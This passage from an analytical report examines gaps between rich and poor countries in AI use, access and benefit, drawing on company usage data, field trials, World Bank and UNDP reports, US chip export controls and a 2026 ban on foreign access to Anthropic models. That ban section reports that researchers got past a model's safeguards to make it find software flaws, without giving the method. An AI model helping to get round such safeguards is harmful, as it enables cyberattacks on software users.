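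The same may be happening in poorer countries. Microsoft had found that countries whose main languages have little written material for training AI, such as Laos and Malawi, used AI less than their income and internet access would predict. By early 2026 Laos was among the fastest-growing countries, with a rise of 31%. Vietnam, Cambodia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan each grew by about 25%, also faster than the North. (Iran and Russia are on the list as well, but those are countries where Microsoft has little data.)

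Since the South grew by only 18% overall, many other countries in it must have grown more slowly. So although the ratio between North and South was stable, a group of Asian countries is catching up while other countries are falling behind in proportion. This resembles the split that Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes predicted for incomes, though less than a year of chatbot data is a weak test. Japan and South Korea count as part of the North, so their growth helped widen the gap between North and South.

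### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

The other main sources are two AI companies' records of their own customers. The September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index* divides each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude model by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

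A country with 1% more GDP per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much per person. This is far more than the ratio of 1.8 between North and South in Microsoft's series, partly because the North and South figures are broad averages and partly because Microsoft counts people while Anthropic counts conversations, so a country with many heavy users scores higher on Anthropic's measure. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, and Anthropic does not offer it in China or Russia.

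The January 2026 edition looked at changes over about the next three months. American states with low use were catching up with the others, fast enough to equalise use per person within two to five years if the trend continued. Anthropic calculated that this would be about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the 20th century. But across countries, use remained as concentrated as before, and GDP per person still explained most of the differences.

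American states share a language, a currency, a legal system and much of their infrastructure, so the states that lag in AI use are mostly just at an earlier stage of adoption. Countries differ in all these ways. The comparison suggests that AI can spread very quickly where conditions are similar, and that differences in local conditions hold back the countries that lag. However, the five-year forecast rests on only three months of data, and even the poorest state is rich by world standards.

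OpenAI's data look more encouraging. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) compares weekly ChatGPT users as a share of each country's internet users in May 2024 and May 2025. Growth was especially strong in countries with a GDP per person between $10,000 and $40,000. OpenAI also reported that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

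High growth rates are easier to reach from a low base. If AI use went from 1% to 5% in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, use would have grown four times as fast in the poor country, but the gap would have widened from 19 percentage points to 35.

Even so, OpenAI's result implies that the ratio of AI use in rich countries to AI use in poor ones was falling, which Microsoft and Anthropic do not find. Part of the disagreement comes from counting only internet users, which makes AI use look much more equal than it is across whole populations. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South have internet access. Dividing the shares of people using AI in early 2026 by these figures shows that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.8.

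This cannot explain the whole disagreement, because internet access changes slowly and OpenAI measured growth. The dates may matter more, since OpenAI's comparison ended in May 2025, when Microsoft's series was just beginning. Poor countries could have caught up quickly while ChatGPT was reaching people who already had a phone, a connection and some English, and then slowed once most of those people had tried it. Price may also matter, because ChatGPT has a popular free version and many of Claude's heaviest users pay.

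All three companies agree that people in richer countries use AI more, and none has found poor countries closing the gap in percentage points.

### Use and output

Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries. Students who learn faster may eventually raise output, but a country where people use AI mostly for homework has less of what Coefficient Giving calls productive use than you would expect from its number of users.

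Even in the United States, the leading economy, AI appears to have had little effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). American consumers and firms are adopting AI rapidly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Productivity has grown faster lately, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes probably predate generative AI.

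If a third of working-age Americans use AI with little effect on national productivity, the South's lower use cannot yet have cost it much income. The usage data therefore cannot show how large the income gap will be once AI does raise output.

User counts will become less informative as AI systems do more work alone. A Vietnamese factory owner who ran a thousand AI engineers would count as one user in Microsoft's series, the same as a teenager who used a chatbot. If superintelligence arrives, a country with few users could have a far larger AI workforce than a country with many. The computing power working for each country would then be a better measure of its AI use than its number of users.

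### How far behind the open models are

A country can have access to excellent AI even if few of its people use it. Most countries can rent the best public models on the day of release, so their lag in access is close to zero. Countries that cannot, or that do not want to depend on a foreign company, can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the delay from benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the delay was about twice Raschka's three-month figure, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models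 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A follower may therefore be nearly level in general ability but further behind in a skill that matters for its defence.

Free models reach people whom other companies do not serve. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and offers a free chatbot. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, where the telecoms company Huawei helps promote it, people use DeepSeek two to four times as much as in other regions.

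The lag in models is three to seven months, while the lag in use between the Global North and South is about three years. Shortening the lag in models would do little to shorten the lag in use. Kenyans and Americans can already download the same model, and the difference in how many of them use AI has other causes.

A country that downloads a model also has to run it, and the largest open models need expensive chips and a good deal of electricity. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only a tenth as many copies. For example, it might run ten thousand AI engineers at the leader's level of three months ago while the leader runs a hundred thousand at today's level, and it would get far less work done.

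A three-month lag also puts a follower further behind when progress is faster. Sytsma assumes that software improvements currently double AI's effective computing power every six months. At that pace, a follower three months behind has about 70% of the leader's effective computing power. Davidson estimates that in a fast intelligence explosion, a follower six months behind would have a millionth of the leader's, which implies about a thousandth for a follower three months behind.

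The closed models in Raschka's comparison are all ones the public can use. If the leading company kept its best systems for itself, as Kokotajlo expects, followers would be further behind than the benchmarks show. Followers also depend on developers choosing to publish their models' weights. If those developers stopped, a country that could not rent a closed model would be left with the last version it had downloaded, and it would fall another month behind every month until it could build something better.

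## Field trials and studies of readiness in poorer countries

Researchers have given AI to some people in poorer countries and withheld it from others to test whether it makes them better off, which usage figures cannot show. If AI mainly fills in for missing teachers, doctors and managers, it should help most where they are scarcest and narrow the gap between countries. The gap should persist or widen if AI mainly benefits people who already have skills and equipment.

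### Who gained from AI advice and tutoring

In narrow tasks, AI has tended to help weaker workers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites customer support, professional writing and software development, where AI lets less expert people do more advanced work.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as farms and car washes. From May to November 2023, half of them could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide (ICTworks, 2024). Four in five owners had never used generative AI before (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

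On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to revenues or profits. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues think the results differed because the groups followed different parts of it. An owner who gets suggestions to advertise, cut prices or buy more stock still has to know which of these the business can afford.

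Where people live may matter as much as their own experience. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examines 12.8 million new firms in China and finds that people started more firms after the release of ChatGPT, mainly in regions that already had more AI-related skills. Small-scale and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase, so beginners did benefit if they lived in these regions, perhaps because they could find customers and skilled help nearby. The study counts new firms, many of which may fail.

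AI tutoring has produced clearer gains. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, where students of about 15 practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, in June and July 2024. The researchers picked the participants by lottery from students who had volunteered. Pairs shared a computer for up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. Teachers gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task.

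After six weeks, the lottery winners scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English. They also scored 0.21 higher on the regular end-of-year exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. A gain of about 0.25 would move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Some of the improvement may come from the extra hours of English rather than the AI.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain on their full test, 0.31 standard deviations, with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The number of years is high partly because students in poorer countries usually learn little in a year. By the World Bank's conversion, students in low- and middle-income countries need at least 4.7 years of schooling to gain one standard deviation, so an ordinary year adds only about 0.2 standard deviations.

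Students at every level gained, but those with better grades and from better-off families gained more. Girls also gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores.

The best newer trial of AI in schools had a similar result. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. From October to December 2025, a random half of the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons, while the others had only their usual lessons. All the teachers had the same training. The Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones, so extra teaching time is less likely to explain the result than in Nigeria.

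Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations on average, though the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside contractor wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

Students who started ahead again gained more, by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of their initial lead. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started the same distance below gained only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI do not expect more accurate AI or better explanations to fix this on their own. They suspect that weaker students lack motivation, reading ability and experience with computers.

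The students in Sierra Leone used a much better model than those in Nigeria, but each hour of use was associated with a smaller gain, about 0.016 standard deviations compared with 0.021. The comparison is rough because the subjects, ages and tests differed, but it gives no sign that two years of progress in AI had made tutoring more effective.

These trials suggest that AI tutoring widens gaps within a class, but it might still narrow the gap between countries. The World Bank gives 17 estimates of the effect of AI tutoring, drawn from six studies, and they average 0.12 standard deviations. The largest is from the United States, and the next three, which range from 0.21 to 0.36, are from Ghana and Nigeria. Students with few good teachers may have more to gain from an AI tutor. However, the World Bank warns that small pilot studies can overstate the average effect, and nobody has yet run the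 same trial in both a rich country and a poor one.

It is also unclear whether the gains last. The Nigerian students took their test at the end of the programme. In Sierra Leone, data collection finished on 10 December, according to the AEA RCT Registry, five days after the last lessons. De Simone and colleagues project that a full year of sessions would add between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations, but this assumes that every later session would help as much as the first twelve.

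Some students may also come to depend on the AI. In a Turkish trial that the World Bank describes, students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but worse than the other students once they lost access. A version with safeguards against simply giving answers largely avoided this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes another trial in which neither unrestricted nor guided use of AI affected students' scores on an exam taken without it.

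### Better medical decisions, but not clearly better health

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per thousand people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their notes during visits. The tool shows a green, yellow or red light, depending on how serious a likely mistake is.

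*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

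A stricter trial, with results released in 2026, enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have prevented some failures or none. Because failures were rare in both groups, even a trial this large could easily miss a modest benefit.

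The tool did improve the officers' written work. The odds that reviewers would find the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher with the tool, which cost four US cents per patient.

Patients did not clearly benefit, perhaps partly because officers often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed a thousand red alerts and judged more than nine in ten to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed only a fifth of them in full and disregarded almost a quarter. As with the Kenyan business owners, receiving good advice did not ensure that they acted on it.

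Patients also need more than a correct decision. Officers using the tool identified 1,447 adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes, but only 74 of them had a diabetes test. Testing was about as rare without the tool. If only one at-risk patient in twenty gets tested, even an AI that identified everyone at risk would find few additional cases. Agweyu and colleagues do not establish why testing was rare. If the reason was price, a better AI could explain to patients why the test was worthwhile but would not make it more affordable.

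Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool had not alerted her to an illness she had missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medicine, and the child may need surgery. The same alert would have helped much less in a village with no specialist within reach.

Penda is also unusually well organised. It has had electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of automatic reminders helped to raise compliance with clinical guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. Worse clinics might gain more from AI Consult, but many could not run it. The other trials also estimate the effects of AI only where the basic equipment is already in place. The Nigerian schools took part because they had computer labs, and the Kenyan business owners could use WhatsApp.

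### The World Bank's case for small AI

According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries "do in a decade what might otherwise take a century" if their governments quickly improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions.

The *World Development Report* bases its argument on the shortage of experts in low-income countries, which have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries. Training enough specialists would take generations, but a country can use an AI model that somebody else has paid to develop. The World Bank therefore advises most developing countries to adapt existing models to local needs rather than build frontier models themselves.

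It describes "small AI", which does one narrow job or works with very basic equipment, as especially promising. Some of these systems run on a phone with no internet connection. Others use a large model in a distant data centre, which people reach by text message or voice call. An app called Nuru, which can work offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor called Rori for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly a year's worth of learning, at a cost of about five dollars each.

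In Bangladesh, AI that reads eye scans let clinics check almost 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. However, another tool for the same disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, an AI assistant recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries. The World Bank therefore expects larger gains from tools adapted to local conditions than from imported ones.

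The evidence is much thinner in other areas. A search described by the World Bank found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a poor setting, and only 17 of those measured its effect on health, the quality of care or costs. The World Bank does not yet consider language models a priority for frontline clinics.

Its growth figures are also less encouraging than its slogan. They come from the most optimistic scenario it reports for the 2020s, and the last two rows of the table below are derived from them.

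| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in advanced economies | 1.2% a year | 3.6% a year |
| Growth in developing economies | 4.1% a year | 4.9% a year |
| Developing economies' advantage | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Time to halve the ratio between their outputs | 25 years | 56 years |

Both groups become richer faster, but catching up takes more than twice as long. The figures are for whole economies, and populations grow faster in developing countries, so income per person would catch up even more slowly.

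The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones if present trends continue. About two-thirds of the difference comes from wider adoption in advanced economies, which governments elsewhere could try to match. AI also helps less in the poorest countries because most workers there farm, sell goods or do other manual work that a chatbot cannot do for them. Robots run by a superintelligence could do that work, so this obstacle might not outlast the current kind of AI.

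### How UNDP's account differs

UNDP published its full report, *The Next Great Divergence*, in December 2025. It deals mostly with Asia and the Pacific, where average income is nearly two hundred times as high in Singapore as in Afghanistan. UNDP expects AI to widen such gaps.

The first is through a difference in capability, with some countries building AI industries while others have trouble using AI at all. Six economies in the region have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms between them, and China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents. But about a quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet. Women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

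UNDP also expects the harm from AI to fall mostly on the people least prepared for it. In one sample, 4.7% of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4% of men's. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5% in recent years. Countries with weak power systems could host data centres that strain their grids and earn them little.

The World Bank, by contrast, estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. By these estimates, workers in rich countries are at greater risk of losing their jobs to AI, although they usually have better protection if they do.

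Countries that sell office work abroad, such as India and the Philippines, face a more direct threat. According to the World Bank, the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025. But the Bank also cites studies that found AI had no effect on outsourcing, or increased it by making workers more productive.

The World Bank and UNDP both expect gaps to widen unless governments act, and both recommend training, better infrastructure and shared computing centres for groups of countries. They differ in emphasis. The World Bank stresses that poor countries can become richer than they are now, while UNDP stresses that they may fall further behind. The World Bank's optimistic growth scenario partly supports both views, because poor countries grow faster but catch up with rich ones more slowly.

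### What better AI could fix by itself

Many of the obstacles that both organisations name come from a lack of knowledge, which better AI should reduce. Firms in developing countries told the World Bank that they did not use AI mainly because they knew too little about it and it cost too much. A better AI could explain how to use it, and prices have been falling. More than three-quarters of the lower-income governments in another World Bank survey complained of poor support for local languages. A new model can largely solve that problem, as happened in South Korea.

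Better AI could also work around illiteracy. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. They could still talk to an AI over the phone, and it might teach them to read.

Missing data is harder to deal with. AI can make old paper records usable, but only if someone kept them. In Brazil, a system called VICTOR cut the time needed to decide whether a case could go to the Supreme Court from 40 minutes to five seconds, partly by turning scanned documents into searchable text. But if a family has farmed a field for three generations without papers, someone has to go and find out where the boundaries are.

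Providing electricity and internet connections takes physical work. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), 2.2 billion people are still offline. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. An AI that runs offline needs less infrastructure, but its users still need electricity to charge their phones. Reliability can matter a lot even for simple software. When an app for community health workers in Mali became more reliable, the workers were more than twice as likely to complete the expected number of home visits.

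Poor infrastructure seems more likely to prolong a gap between regions than to make it permanent. People can build power lines once they have the money and equipment, and the World Bank and its partners aim to bring energy to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. A country waiting for a grid will follow the leader's path once the grid arrives, although explosive growth elsewhere would put it further behind with each year of waiting.

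Institutions are a more likely cause of a lasting gap, because some people gain from leaving them as they are. Suppose an AI designs, for free, an irrigation system that could double a farmer's harvest. The farmer needs a loan to build it, and the bank will lend only if a court would enforce the contract. If the judge takes bribes, the bank will refuse, and neither waiting nor a better design will solve the problem.

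Other ministries are honest but fail to act. The World Bank found that governments struggle to choose, buy and test AI systems, and that many pilot projects never expand. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda has published a national AI strategy. Some countries may use AI well without a strategy, but the lack of strategies suggests that many governments are not giving AI much attention.

### Whether far more capable AI could help with institutions too

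All the AI in these trials is now out of date, and it only gave advice or lessons. A system that could do the whole job could study a struggling Kenyan shopkeeper's accounts, order the stock, track what sold and correct its own mistakes, rather than leaving the shopkeeper to choose from a list of ideas. In a clinic, it could arrange the diabetes test, find a cheaper laboratory and remind the patient to come back. Poor judgement and lack of follow-up might then matter much less than they did in the trials.

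AI already helps some public institutions. Kenya's courts use a predictive algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, and the algorithm has made successful mediation more likely. South Africa's automated system assessed 5.8 million tax returns in 2025. In Brazil, AI models predict which local governments are at high risk of corruption, so that auditors know where to look. A much more capable AI could presumably hear small disputes within a day at almost no cost and check every government purchase.

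This argument is strong where institutions are weak because they lack trained staff, which is common in poor countries. A court with a ten-year backlog may have honest judges but too few clerks. Giving it the equivalent of a thousand good clerks might help local businesses more than any advice to their owners.

This argument is less convincing where officials do not want the institution to work. In each of these examples, a court, tax office or audit body chose to use the system and had the power to act on the results. In Ukraine, software that looks for suspicious public purchases sends complaints to law enforcement, but investigators still have to pursue them. A corrupt minister could ignore the warnings or cancel the software.

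More capable AI would also strengthen governments that do not want to reform. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance technology, such as facial recognition, after political unrest. Such a government could use superintelligence to find its opponents more easily and collect more revenue without reforming its courts.

A superintelligence might still find a way around such people. It could show voters how much corruption costs them, or work out a deal that paid officials more to allow reform than to block it. If AI made a country's potential income many times larger, there would be plenty of money for such deals. But someone would have to let the AI negotiate them, and a government would have good reason to keep out a foreign AI it suspected of trying to change how the country was run.

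## Episodes of exclusion and refusal

A government can also create a gap deliberately, by cutting another country off from AI or by refusing AI from abroad. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips for four years, and in June 2026 it barred every foreigner from two AI models for less than three weeks. Other governments have rejected foreign chatbots and chips. A much older barrier, between North and South Korea, has lasted about 80 years.

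### The foreign-access ban of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

The US government had already objected to one of these partners. In early June, Anthropic had added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied at once. SK Telecom denied having such ties, although The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes that its parent group has major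 business interests in China.

Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

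The order was an export control, a government rule that restricts who abroad may receive or access a product or technology. It was the first known US export control on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Users could switch to Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or to a competitor's. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month, according to Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*.

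US organizations regained access first. The South China Morning Post (2026), in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, reports that on 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to its other partners, including foreign ones.

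To end the ban, Anthropic made concessions, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It promised officials early access to future models for testing, prompt reports of misuse, and computing power for joint research.

The ban probably protected very little. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the US government had no power to shut down. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but the government's decision to lift the controls is consistent with it.

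The ban also hurt the United States, where customers lost access to the models too. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, had just filed to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off its products again. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

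A country that rents its AI can therefore lose it within hours, over a dispute it has no part in. No foreign government could have switched off a country's steam engines. The quick reversal is only partly reassuring, since the ban was so damaging partly because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. If AI companies start checking nationality, a future government could exclude foreigners without hurting American users, and would have less reason to lift the ban.

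Governments can also restrict access without issuing an order. On the day the government partly reopened Mythos, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of vetted partners.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

The controls on AI chips have lasted much longer. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the restrictions a year later. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips need.

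Companies adapted to each rule. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made a weaker chip, the H800, for China to comply with the first controls. The 2023 rule then covered the H800 too. DeepSeek used H800s to build its V3 and R1 models, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.

The most ambitious plan was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have divided the world into three tiers. Close allies would have had fairly free access to chips. The list of these allies reproduced by JD Supra, a legal news site, includes Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have been shut out. Most other countries, including Poland, India and Brazil, would have faced licence requirements and limits on quantity. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced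 models.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the new administration announced it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies. The United States dominated the supply of AI chips but could not get even its allies to accept a worldwide ranking.

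Policy towards China has also wavered. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* let officials consider each application to export the more powerful H200 instead of presuming refusal. This applied only if China received no more than half as many chips as American customers and no American order was delayed.

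In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster.

The controls tightened again in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold for this is equivalent to roughly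 760 H200s, which is small for a company training frontier models.

The rule also now requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that the chips will end up in China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for permission that an American-owned company in Malaysia does not need, so Malaysia could host a large AI industry but own little of it. The same rule formally repealed most of the three-tier system, including its control on model weights.

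### How far the chip controls slowed China

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei is the main domestic substitute.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 880,000 | 23 million |

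Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

The main bottleneck is memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in usable memory equal to ten times its domestic supply that year would raise its output to only about 11%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses generous assumptions about Huawei and still finds its output falling from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. That article argues for keeping the controls, but its 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's.

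China has access to more AI computing power than Huawei's output suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates its share at about an eighth of the world total. Some of this comes from legal imports and smuggling, but most comes from domestic companies and from renting over the internet, which the November rule targets.

The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. The controls have slowed China and pushed it to build substitutes, but these are unlikely to make up for the lost chips this decade. Nobody can say exactly how much the controls have slowed China, since Huawei might have trailed Nvidia anyway. The clearest loss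 is the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

China's best open-weight model is nevertheless only about three months behind the best public American ones, so the controls seem to have limited the quantity of AI China can run more than its quality. Being able to run less AI is a modest handicap while people do most of the work, but it would be a much larger one if AI did most of it.

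Chip controls do little to protect other countries from falling behind the frontier, but they do not remove the existing substitutes either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Such substitutes can be weak on important tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released two weeks after the Fable ban ended. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had that full advantage.

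### Governments that refuse foreign AI

Follower countries sometimes block AI products themselves. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline at the end of March 2023, and it returned four weeks later after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. In February 2025, South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over privacy concerns, and downloads resumed after about ten weeks. People in both countries had other chatbots, and each company could satisfy the regulator with fairly small changes.

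Companies also hold products back because of local law. Google's Bard chatbot reached the European Union in July 2023, two months after its release in some 180 other countries and territories. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after American ones, and blamed the EU's competition rules for the delay. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe altogether.

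None of this has kept Europeans from using AI, and several European countries have higher rates of use than the United States. By the formula for the income ratio, a five-month delay to all new technology would leave the leader less than 1% richer at today's growth rates, but about 2.3 times as rich if growth were 200% a year. A regulator that took five months over each decision would therefore do far more economic damage during an intelligence explosion than it does today, although it might also have better reasons to be careful.

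China's refusal is more deliberate. The government requires public AI services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. Leading American companies do not offer their chatbots there anyway.

China also turns away chips that the United States is willing to sell. Beijing issues import licences case by case, and it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, seven months after Washington relaxed its export rule. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company is understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but must keep most of them outside the mainland.

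If both companies used their full allowance, they would gain computing power equal to nearly a quarter of everything Huawei is expected to make this year. Beijing is forgoing much of that computing power at home to protect the market for Chinese chips. This could work if Huawei eventually catches up, but it would be a bad mistake if the next few years decide who leads in AI, because China would have lengthened its own lag during those years.

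### North and South Korea

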